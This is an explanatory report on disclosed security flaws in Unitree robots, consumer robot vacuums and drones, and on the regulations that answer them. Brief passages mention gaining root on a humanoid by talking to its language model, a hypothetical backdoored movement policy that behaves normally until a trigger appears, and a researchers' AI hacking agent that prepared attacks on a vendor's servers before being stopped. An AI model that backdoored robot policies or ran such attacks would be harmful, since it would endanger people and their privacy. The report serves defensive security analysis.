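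According to Laflamme's timeline, Unitree answered his first email within a day. It had reproduced both flaws by 18 November 2025, and a day later it opened an official vulnerability-reporting programme. Unitree fixed the second flaw in version 1.1.13, released on 24 February 2026, nearly four months after he submitted the evidence. In the meantime, somebody passed his confidential report to people outside the company, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently by mistake. Laflamme still found Unitree's security staff prompt and respectful, but thought there were too few of them.

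The first flaw no longer worked on the ordinary Go2 by version 1.1.11, which hid the relevant message topics. It still worked on the same version of the EDU model, which is sold for research and teaching. Unitree will probably leave it there because researchers who program the robot themselves need much of the access that an attacker wants. Restricting that access to a separate, trusted network would be a reasonable compromise, but the university or company that owns the robot has to set one up.

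Another flaw followed in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes a critical failure to check input in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a severity score of 9.4. It reports no known attacks using the flaw.

### Bluetooth without pairing

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU humanoid. INCIBE lists them as affecting firmware up to version 1.5.2.

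Exploiting CVE-2026-76639 requires access to a network near the robot. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the vulnerability combines three weaknesses. A component that passes outside messages to the robot's internal components did not authenticate the sender. Any user account on the robot could read a stored, fixed encryption key. The upload function of the robot's chat assistant did not check where it saved files.

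An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth. The G1 accepted the first setup messages without pairing, the step in which two devices establish trust. Later steps required secret key material specific to that robot, which was safer than using one key for the whole fleet. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service checked that a request for the key came from a valid Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot. An attacker could therefore obtain the key for somebody else's G1. They could then exploit a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and overwrites adjacent memory.

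INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as possible without credentials. In Laflamme's demonstration it took a Unitree account, though not the owner's.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July, before the disclosure, and this stopped the demonstrated attack. Someone who already had a robot's key, or whose account was linked to the robot, could still have reached the remaining faults. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, should block the whole chain, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. Unitree paid him $6,700 for the work. He also showed that one hijacked G1 could infect another, but tested this with only two robots in one room.

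| Flaw | Robots | Where the attacker starts | Main faults | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-35027 (UniPwn) | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | Shared key, unchecked input | Worked on Go2 version 1.1.7, later versions apparently closed |
| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 | Same network | Missing authentication | Closed on the ordinary model, probably not on EDU |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 | Owner's phone app | Unchecked programs | Version 1.1.13 |
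| CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU | Nearby network | Missing authentication, readable key, unchecked file path | 1.5.5.0, unconfirmed |
| CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU | Bluetooth range | No pairing, missing ownership check, unchecked input | Cloud check in July 2026, firmware 1.5.5.0 unconfirmed |

### What trained models add after a takeover

None of these flaws let attackers in through a learned component. The chat assistant comes closest, but its flaw was in ordinary code that saved a file, which would have been just as unsafe without a language model. However, the speakers at the Chaos Computer Club did gain root access to a Unitree humanoid by talking to its language model. Activant Capital, an investment firm, also blames an AI model for a demonstration in which a hijacked robot infected its neighbours, though the documented Bluetooth flaws produce that effect without one.

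Learned components can increase the harm an attacker does after taking over a robot. The G1 has a depth camera, a lidar and two microphones, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that its voice service listens continuously without any sign to the people nearby. Unlike a simple hidden recorder, a robot that can recognise speech can also turn a conversation into text before sending it anywhere, although nobody has demonstrated this on a G1. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of text. The audio, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, takes about 7.2 megabytes, over 130 times as much, so the transcript is easier to hide in normal traffic.

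An attacker with root access could also replace the robot's movement policy. In legged robots, this policy is often a neural network trained in simulation by trial and reward to turn joint readings into motor commands. The replacement might make the robot walk normally until a trigger appears, and inspecting the file would reveal little because it consists of millions of numbers. The robot could check a digital signature on the network, but the attacker may be able to remove the check unless separate hardware performs it. None of the researchers tried replacing a policy. An attacker who only wanted the robot to fall or hit something could send it harmful commands directly instead.

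Third, an attacker could copy the trained model. The G1 encrypts its configuration files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke the outer layer because every unit they examined used the same key, but they only partly worked out the inner one. They did not report extracting a movement policy, so it is unclear how well the encryption protects one.

A hijacked robot is also a computer inside the owner's network. The team ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own processor, where it mapped the connections to Unitree's servers and prepared ways to attack them. The team stopped the agent before it carried out any attacks. None of this involved the robot's own models, so another hijacked device with a fast enough processor, such as a printer, could have been used in the same way.

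### A report every 300 seconds

The same paper contains the best-known evidence about what data a G1 sends back to Unitree. Its authors have a professional interest in the subject. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company that develops the hacking agent, and the paper concludes by recommending defences built on that kind of AI. Makris and Finisterre discovered UniPwn and reported their findings to Unitree before publication.

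The G1 encrypts its connection to the servers, so someone watching the network can see when the robot sends data, how much it sends and to which address, but not the content. The team therefore recorded the data inside the robot, at the function that programs call to encrypt it. Over ten minutes on 9 September 2025, they captured reports of 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes, sent every 300 seconds. At that interval, the robot would send only two or three reports in ten minutes.

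Each report listed the battery's charge, temperature and voltage, the robot's orientation, and the torque and temperature of every joint. It also listed which functions were on, such as voice and perception, and how much memory and processing power the robot was using. The connections opened within five seconds of start-up and recovered automatically after an interruption. The team found no notice to the user and no request for consent.

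The paper also describes the G1 as a surveillance device that can relay sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the evidence is indirect. The team saw audio, video and lidar streams moving between programs inside the robot, and found software for sending video to Amazon's cloud. They did not see any of this data leave the robot in the captured reports, and acknowledge that their "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". The video software could also let an owner watch through the camera remotely.

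The paper's own traffic figures don't settle the question, because they conflict. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds amounts to an average of

$$\frac{4{,}600 \times 8}{300} \approx 123 \text{ bits per second}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes a day. But the paper gives the rate to the main server as 1.03 megabits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. Sustained for a day, that would be about 11 gigabytes, easily enough for compressed video. One possible explanation is that 1.03 megabits a second was the speed during a brief burst, since a report would then take only 36 milliseconds to send. The paper, however, gives a rate of 0.39 megabits a second for a second server and calls it steady. If that is right, the G1 was sending far more than the reports the team read.

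An owner could look for signs that the robot is sending video by measuring how much data leaves it over a whole day, which doesn't require breaking any encryption. A total of a few megabytes would rule out continuous video. Several gigabytes would not prove that the robot was sending video, but the owner would have good reason to ask Unitree what the data was.

Later accounts did not distinguish what the team saw from what it suspected. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches (2025), *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a longer report on the same robot, lists audio and visual data among the information sent to outside servers. Help Net Security includes the leak in its headline, *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* then states that researchers have demonstrated covert transmission of audio, video and spatial data to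 China.

There is stronger evidence for the risk on the local network. The internal streams are unencrypted, so someone on the same part of the network can listen to them. The chat service also doesn't check its server's certificate, the digital proof of the server's identity. Someone who controlled the Wi-Fi could therefore impersonate the server and receive what people said to the robot.

Even the confirmed reports may matter for privacy, because joint movements and active functions can show when somebody is at home and using the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that Unitree violated European data protection law's requirements to have a legal basis and to inform people. Their own legal interpretation depends partly on whether such readings count as personal data.

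### The channel that delivers the patches

Unitree's cloud connection caused part of the August problem but also allowed the quickest fix. The ownership check that the company added to its server in July protected every G1 against the demonstrated attack, including those whose owners never install updates. The February fix for the Go2 also arrived over the internet. Telemetry can help with safety too. For example, the temperature of a knee joint can show that it is wearing out before the robot falls on someone.

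But whoever controls that channel can change the software on every connected robot. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that a single update could one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks manufacturers could reduce the danger by properly applying existing good practice for cyber-physical systems.

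The most important such practice is to sign each update so that the robot can reject a forged one. As with a drone's map file, a signature does not protect against the supplier, or against a government that can compel the supplier to cooperate. Releasing updates in stages can limit the damage. If a harmful update goes first to 1% of a fleet of 100,000 robots, only 1,000 are affected before anyone has a chance to notice. However, staged release also makes the other 99,000 robots wait longer for a genuine security patch.

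The G1 has two server connections, one for the program that handles updates and one for the program that reports the robot's state. An owner who blocks both at the router stops the reports but also stops receiving patches. A robot needs to send little more than its model and version number to check for an update, so a manufacturer could let owners turn off the state reports and still receive patches.

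### American restrictions on foreign drones and robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it in the United States. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk, and it can't approve new models of that equipment. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, a day after receiving a finding from national security officials that all such equipment posed an unacceptable risk. Holland & Knight's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* describes later exemptions for some drones and a procedure for requesting conditional approval.

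According to the FCC's public notice (2026), a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent its findings on 27 July 2026. The next day, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters to the list. Fenwick's *FCC bans new foreign produced advanced robotic devices and power inverters* (2026) explains that the definition includes humanoids, quadrupeds and autonomous mobile robots that meet certain criteria. The rule isn't limited to China, so new Japanese or German robots of this kind also need an exemption.

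Under the measure, companies can still sell models that already have approval, and owners can still use them. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC also suspended some of its own rules so that these models can receive security updates until 2029. The regulator faced the same trade-off as the owners. It considers foreign-made robots a risk, but a robot that can no longer receive patches from its foreign manufacturer would be a greater one. The FCC may go further for some drones. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes a separate proposal to stop imports and sales of "military-grade" foreign drones that already have approval.

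One objection to the restriction is that the faults in Unitree's robots have little to do with where they are made. Shared keys and missing ownership checks come from poor engineering, and an American manufacturer can make the same mistakes. The restriction also does nothing about a G1 already in an American laboratory. However, inspecting a robot's current software cannot show what its manufacturer might add in a later update under pressure from its government. The restriction addresses that danger better than it addresses hacking, while a rule requiring authenticated setup, unique keys and signed updates from every manufacturer would address hacking better.

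### How Unitree compares with other makers

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticize the G1's security but call it the most mature they have observed in a commercial robot. In their comparison table, they credit the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own findings about shared keys. They also compare it with an "industry average" without naming the robots behind that average. Their judgement therefore rests on experience rather than measurement.

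Other robots have also had serious flaws. The security firm IOActive (2026) recalls testing more than a dozen robots in 2017, from manufacturers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots. It found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and used some of them to take over industrial arms designed to work beside people. A more recent case is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page of controller version 5.5.0 without logging in, then watch through the robot's cameras and steer it. A second flaw let an attacker join a session unnoticed, and a third let them lock out the real operator. INCIBE listed no fix for any of the three, whereas Unitree had at least responded to each of Laflamme's reports.

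The Robotic Hacking Community launched a database on 2 December 2026 to collect publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, which may eventually allow fairer comparisons. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group is linked to the DEF CON hacker conference and had help from VicOne, a security firm. VicOne seems to be closely involved, because a description of the group's robot hacking village on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind a VicOne laboratory as the organisers.

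The first analysis covers 1,134 records of security flaws up to 16 November 2026. An attacker could exploit 897 of these flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical access to the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 required neither a login nor any action by the user. The group confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software, though manufacturers may have fixed others without announcing it. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

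The published figures do not show what share of the flaws concern learned components. The AI software category does not measure this, because a program that loads or runs a model can have an ordinary bug, as the G1's chat assistant did. Even a complete count would probably be too low, because an attack such as a printed patch that misdirects a robot arm exploits a tendency shared by many models and rarely gets a CVE number. A missing password readily gets one because it is clear who should fix it and how.

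## Robot vacuums, cloud accounts and images from inside homes

In autumn 2020, workers in Venezuela posted pictures from inside strangers' homes to private groups on Facebook, Discord and other sites. One set showed a young woman on the toilet, and another image showed a boy of about eight or nine lying in a hallway, his face clearly visible. Test versions of the Roomba J7, a robot vacuum made by the American company iRobot, had taken the pictures with their front cameras. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and reported the leak on 19 December 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (2022) reproduces much of that report.

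The workers had the images because their job was to label them so that iRobot could train its robots to recognise objects, and nobody had broken into a robot or a server to get them.

### From a hallway to a Facebook group

The robots recorded images in homes in North America, Europe and Asia and sent them to iRobot's servers. iRobot passed them to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that pays contractors around the world to label data. A vision model learns to recognise objects such as cables and socks from many pictures in which people have marked them. Pictures from real homes are especially useful because they contain the kind of clutter and odd lighting in which the robot will operate. According to Proteus-Cyber's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online*, a repost of an Insider article, over 95% of iRobot's image data came from the homes of employees or volunteers.

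HotHardware reports that Scale AI, one of several labelling companies involved, received more than two million images from iRobot. The 15 images known to have leaked are fewer than one in 130,000 of that total, although MIT Technology Review's interviews suggest there were more.

The workers apparently meant no harm. Eileen Guo, who investigated the leak, explains in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that they wanted help identifying unfamiliar objects in homes very different from their own. According to Guo, a note on the screenshot of the woman told labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context, so the most intimate picture in the set had reached a worker who didn't need to label it.

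One labeller had covered the woman's face with a black circle, but nobody had hidden the other faces. iRobot said it had protected people's identities by separating the images from all identifying information. Pete Warden, a computer vision researcher, objected that a face is itself identifying and that people can't change their faces as they would a password.

### What the testers had agreed to

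iRobot's chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, replied in iRobot's *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. Angle wrote that the images came from specially modified robots used by employees and paid data collectors, not from customers. Each robot had a neon green sticker saying that it was recording video, and the participants had acknowledged how iRobot would collect the data. The company blamed the labelling contractor for the leak and ended their relationship.

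Nearly a dozen testers then contacted MIT Technology Review, and several shared the agreement they had signed. *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the document, about 1,300 words long, allowed iRobot to use text, video, images and audio for purposes including "machine learning and object detection". In it, iRobot promised that outside vendors would be vetted and bound by strict confidentiality, but did not mention that people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms, but it would not share the agreements for the 15 images, so it is unclear what those testers had read.

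Some testers had expected people to review a few difficult images, but not to label images on this scale. One tester who worked in IT thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly, but objected that a contractor had been able to export the data, a problem that better consent wording would not have fixed.

Consent was also difficult because a home usually has more than one occupant. One person's signature, typically given in return for a gift card worth $30 to $120, had to cover partners, children and guests. iRobot asked participants to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot operated. The company said it notified the people in the 15 images, but the testers who contacted the magazine had received no notice.

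Angle wrote that iRobot was not training its models on customers' images at the time. Owners of the retail J7 could choose to submit images for future training. iRobot told Marketplace that its retail J-series robots immediately deleted any image in which they detected a person.

Ecovacs, a Chinese manufacturer, collected training data from customers. Fell (2024), in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*, reported for Australia's ABC News that the data included photos, videos and voice recordings. Ecovacs said its users were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme. A company spokesperson said the robots anonymised the data before uploading it, in a statement reproduced on the page of *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024).

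### Insults from a Deebot

ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes attacks on Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities. The AI Incident Database dates the first two attacks to 24 May 2024, when attackers shouted racial slurs through a Minnesota lawyer's robot and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Five days later, attackers shouted at an owner in El Paso through a third robot until someone unplugged it. ABC could not establish how many robots the attackers had hacked.

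Researchers already knew of two weaknesses. Dennis Giese, who has looked for flaws in robot vacuums for years, found one of them, a way to reach an Ecovacs robot's camera and microphone over Bluetooth. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* reports that Giese told Ecovacs in December 2023 and that the flaw was still open in October 2024. ABC's reporters used it to take photos of a consenting owner without entering the building, according to their article, which is copied in Loosley (2024), *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*. The flaw doesn't explain attacks in cities so far apart, however, because a Bluetooth attacker has to be nearby.

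Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* explains that a four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the video and remote control, but only the phone app checked it. Because neither the robot nor the server did, someone could skip the check by replacing the app with their own program.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords stolen from other services. According to the company's statement in the Deccan Herald, an investigation found no evidence that the passwords came from a breach of its own systems. Credential stuffing and the missing PIN check may both have played a part, since a reused password would get an attacker into the account and the missing check would then let them use the camera. Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN problem and promised another security update for November 2024.

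### A game controller and nearly 7,000 Romos

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the security token that proved he owned his robot, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a demonstration in which a man's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. The laptop received their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. DJI confirmed the flaw but did not say in its statement how many robots were affected.

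These figures count devices whose messages Azdoufal could receive, not homes he watched. He said he had tested remote control and live video with a friend's help. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked his access to other people's cameras and controls, but he could still use the serial number of a reviewer's robot to get an accurate floor plan of the reviewer's home, in another country. He also opened his own robot's video without entering its PIN.

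DJI said it had found the fault itself in late January. It released a first patch on 8 February, but the patch did not reach every server. On the morning of 10 February, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, about half an hour before Azdoufal showed that he still had access to thousands of robots. A second update that day fixed the fault, and owners did not have to do anything.

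At first, DJI said nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Its later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, reports no evidence that anyone misused user data. Other flaws took longer to fix. According to The Verge's *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo*, DJI closed the PIN bypass by late February, but in early March it still expected to need up to a month to fix another flaw, which The Verge had considered too serious to describe.

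### Shark's certificates

Shark vacuums had a similar fault that gave an attacker deeper access. Each robot holds a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 took a robot apart and extracted its certificate. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), anyone with that certificate could send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region (a geographical group of data centres).

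The messages could include commands that another vacuum would run as root, according to Tom's Hardware. An attacker could therefore buy one Shark vacuum, extract its certificate and remotely take over robots in other people's homes. Depending on the model, they could watch through the camera, copy the stored map and read the owner's Wi-Fi password, which the robot kept unencrypted.

Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that the researcher tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region over 24 hours. About 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that this does not mean anyone hacked 674,000 vacuums. The researcher demonstrated the takeover only on two robots they owned. CyberInsider's headline refers to "millions" of vulnerable vacuums, which goes beyond the count, although other regions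 may have contained more.

The researcher told SharkNinja, the manufacturer, about the flaw on 1 March 2026 and published the method on 13 July. SharkNinja fixed it a week later, 141 days after the first report, and told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). The change was on the server, so owners didn't need to install anything. But a stolen Wi-Fi password would still work after the update, so a worried owner would have to change theirs. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

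| Case | Main fault | Scale | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, 2024 | PIN checked only in the app, probably combined with reused passwords | Unknown, three US cases described | Steer, speak, use the camera | PIN issue "resolved", further update promised for November 2024 |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Server did not check ownership | 6,700 devices catalogued | Read maps and status, and at first steer and watch | Server updates on 8 and 10 February |
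| Shark, 2026 | Certificate valid for other robots | 1.5 million serial numbers seen, takeover shown on one other robot | Run root commands, watch, read map and Wi-Fi password | Server update on 20 July |

### Whose robot is it?

A server has to answer two questions before it passes on a command. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes what that person may do. For a user $u$ and a robot $d$, the rule should be

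$$\text{allow}(u,d) = \text{valid}(u) \wedge \text{owns}(u,d)$$

where $\wedge$ means that both conditions must be true. DJI's and Shark's servers checked that the token or certificate was genuine, but not that it belonged to the robot in question. With the full rule, someone who extracts the credential from their own vacuum gains control of the vacuum they already have. Without the second condition, they gain control of every robot on the server.

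Unitree's cloud service had the same flaw and gave out the secret keys of other people's humanoids. The Ecovacs case differs because an attacker with the owner's real password would pass both checks. Verifying the PIN on the server or limiting repeated login attempts would have helped there.

Encrypting the connection doesn't protect against this fault. DJI correctly said that the Romo's data had always travelled encrypted, but the encryption ended at the server, which then sent readable messages to the wrong person. Storing European data in the United States, as DJI did, made no difference either, because Azdoufal could see robots in other regions from Barcelona.

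Ordinary testing can easily miss a fault like this. A developer with one robot and one account sees nothing wrong, because the owner is supposed to have access. To find the fault, a tester needs two robots registered to separate accounts, and tries to control the second robot with the first account's credentials. This takes little enough effort that a manufacturer could run the test automatically before every server update.

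None of these break-ins began with a learned component. But the vacuums have cameras largely to help them recognise obstacles, so the learned component is part of the reason an intruder can see inside the home. A vacuum that navigates with bumpers and a laser scanner can still leak a floor plan, but it can't take photographs of the people who live there.

Other manufacturers' vacuums have had camera security flaws too. According to The Verge, South Korean government agencies reported in 2025 that a flaw in Dreame's X50 Ultra could let hackers watch its camera in real time. The agencies also found that hackers could steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal model. Robot vacuums can be better protected than this, since Samsung's and LG's did well in the same tests.

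### What the manufacturer gains from seeing inside

There are good reasons to send some data out of the home. A robot that has not been trained to recognize a certain kind of cable may drag it across the floor, and pictures from homes where this happens can improve the next version. A video of a robot failing to dock can show a repair team what went wrong. Owners also expect to start the vacuum from work, which normally requires a server to relay the command. But sending this data out puts images of many homes in one company's systems, where one careless contractor or missing security check can expose them.

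The simplest protection is to process images on the robot and not upload them. In a 2020 article on the TensorFlow blog, quoted on Schneier's page, Ecovacs said the neural network should run offline on the robot to protect privacy. But training the network still requires pictures, and four years later Ecovacs was collecting them from customers. To collect fewer of them, a manufacturer can train a shared model without gathering raw images, or pay people to stage rooms, though staged rooms are less varied than real ones.

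DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* describes a Local Data Mode in which the Romo robot vacuum will not upload video or maps. The mode is due on the Romo 2 in the last quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. Owners who use it presumably won't be able to watch the robot's camera from outside the home.

Blurring people before upload lets the manufacturer keep the rest of the picture, which is usually the part it needs. The software has to find the people first. If it processes $N$ images, a share $q$ of them contain a person and it detects a share $r$ of those, the number that slip through is

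$$N\,q\,(1-r)$$

If 5% of two million images contain people and the software detects 99% of those, 1,000 images of people are left unblurred. The detection rate may well be lower for a camera a few centimetres above the floor, which often sees only legs or part of a body. Blurring only faces would be easier, but it would have done little for the woman on the toilet, whose face a labeller had already covered. iRobot's rule of deleting any picture with a person in it is safer than blurring, but it also fails when the software doesn't detect the person.

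Opt-in collection leaves the decision to the owner and may still provide enough data. If 20,000 participants each submitted 100 pictures, they would match the two million that iRobot sent to Scale AI. The pictures would come from people comfortable sharing them, so some kinds of home would probably be missing. The larger problem is that opting in doesn't protect the data afterwards, as it didn't for the Roomba testers.

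With end-to-end encryption, the robot encrypts video with a key that only the owner's devices hold, so the server relays data it can't decrypt. If the Romo's video and maps had been encrypted this way, Azdoufal couldn't have viewed those he received from other people's robots. He might still have learned when each robot was active, and the robots would also have needed a way to reject commands from anyone but their owners. The manufacturer can't use end-to-end encrypted images to train models or diagnose faults unless the owner sends it a readable copy, and an owner who loses the key may lose the recordings.

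DJI now says on its website that end-to-end encryption protects Romo data, but it doesn't specify which data or who holds the keys. These details matter because in its February statement DJI described only encryption between the robot and the server.

| Measure | Roomba leak | Romo fault | Shark fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upload from the robot | Prevents it | Leaves no images or maps on the server | Little help | No training images, harder remote repair |
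| Blurring before upload | Hides the people it detects | No help with maps or live video | No help | Missed people, fewer examples of people for training |
| Opt-in collection | Testers had agreed | No help with maps or live video | No help | Fewer and less varied images |
| End-to-end encryption | No help, since iRobot was the intended recipient | Hides video and maps | Little help | No cloud processing, risk of lost keys |

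The results in the Shark column are poor because the attacker had root access to the robot. They could read the camera images before any software blurred or encrypted them, and they could copy the map from the robot's storage. Only correct authorisation, or disconnecting the robot from the cloud, would have kept them out. Privacy features of this kind therefore can't make up for poor basic security.

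### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Romo already had several security certificates when Azdoufal found the fault, including certification to the European consumer-device standard ETSI EN 303 645, the top "Diamond" rating from the American testing company UL Solutions, and a certificate under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. These schemes mostly concern the device itself, such as whether it has a default password and installs updates securely. In 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD tried to break into a newer Romo and its app and found no problems of medium severity or higher.

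The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, treats server software as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A robot vacuum's remote-control service meets both conditions, so the Act would cover a server's failure to check that a user owns the robot, even if the robot's own software was sound.

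The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on sale, including older robot vacuums.

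"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the owner's permission. A case like the Ecovacs attacks could therefore require a report today, either as an exploited vulnerability or as a severe incident. Shark's flaw probably would not, because the only person known to have used it was a researcher with two vacuums. Whether the Romo case would require a report depends on DJI's "handful of potential exceptions".

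Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must protect against unauthorised access, encrypt data where appropriate and process only the data they need for their intended purpose. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Breaches of the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

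A delay as long as Shark's 141 days would be hard to defend under these rules. But ordinary robot vacuums do not appear to be on the Act's lists of important or critical products, so their manufacturers could generally assess their own compliance. It may still be up to the manufacturer whether anyone checks that one robot's credentials do not give access to another.

The Act would have done little about the Roomba leak, because the robots were not on sale and the images leaked through a contractor who was supposed to have them. In Europe, that kind of handling falls mainly under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. iRobot's agreement named the company as the controller responsible for the testers' data under that law.

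Robots sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the new design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A vacuum bought in 2026 may therefore map and photograph a home for years without having to meet the requirements.

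## Drones that broadcast their identity and position

Remote ID rules in the United States and the European Union require a drone in flight to broadcast an identifying number, its own position and usually its pilot's position. Anyone within range can read the broadcast with a smartphone and a suitable app.

### What the drone sends

The US Federal Aviation Administration issued its remote identification rule in January 2021. Pilots have had to follow it since 16 September 2023, according to the official text, eCFR's *Operating Requirement*. The drone must broadcast from take-off to shutdown, and the pilot must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. Transport Malta's *Remote Identification* gives 1 January 2024 as the start date in Europe for most classes of drone. The lightest European class, under 250 grams, does not need the equipment. The US rule exempts recreational drones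 of up to 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams).

The message content differs slightly between the US and EU systems. The US lists are in the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024) and eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*, and the EU list is in the European Union's drone regulation (2025).

| | US, built-in transmitter | US, add-on module | EU, built-in transmitter |
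|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number or temporary session ID | Module's serial number | Drone's serial number and operator's registration number |
| Drone | Position, altitude, velocity | Position, altitude, velocity | Position, height, course, speed |
| Pilot | Position and altitude of the controller | Position and altitude of the take-off point | Pilot's position, or take-off point if that is unavailable |
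| Emergency status | Yes | No | Yes |

A US drone with a built-in transmitter must broadcast at least one message a second, with positions no more than a second old, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. MAVLink's *Open Drone ID* describes a similar European standard, which requires drones to broadcast their location every second and the other data every three seconds. A 20-minute flight therefore produces at least 1,200 position reports.

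The European message includes a registration number that identifies the operator, so it can link flights by different drones, which a US serial number can't do because it identifies a single drone.

### Who can find the pilot

A police officer who sees a drone over a runway can't read a number painted on its body, and the pilot may be out of sight. The court opinion by Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan and RaceDayQuads LLC v. Stephen Dickson*, explains that the FAA expected Remote ID to help police tell compliant flights from possible threats, reach the pilot quickly and investigate afterwards. The FAA also expected it to help other aircraft locate drones that are hard to see. In 2019, the FAA received an average of six reports a day of unauthorised flights. The number of drones has grown since then. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports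 that more than a million were registered by December 2024 and that most flights are legal.

The broadcast can also protect the privacy of people on the ground. Someone followed by a drone could use it to locate the pilot, which would help a stalking victim more than a printed umbrella would.

The objection to these broadcasts is that people with bad motives can also use them to find the pilot. A thief could find the owner of an expensive drone, and an angry neighbour could confront a pilot who is flying lawfully. The reported altitude of the controller must be within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of the true value 95% of the time, which could narrow the location of a pilot in a block of flats down to a few floors. A pilot who flies from their garden reveals their home address. If they later fly the same drone somewhere else, its unchanged serial number links that flight to the address.

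Private pilots can't turn the broadcast off, although they can fly without it in designated areas if they keep the drone in sight. Security agencies can ask the FAA for permission to fly without it elsewhere.

### The court challenge

Tyler Brennan, a drone user who owns a drone shop, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the US rule. He argued that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The court rejected the challenge on 29 July 2022.

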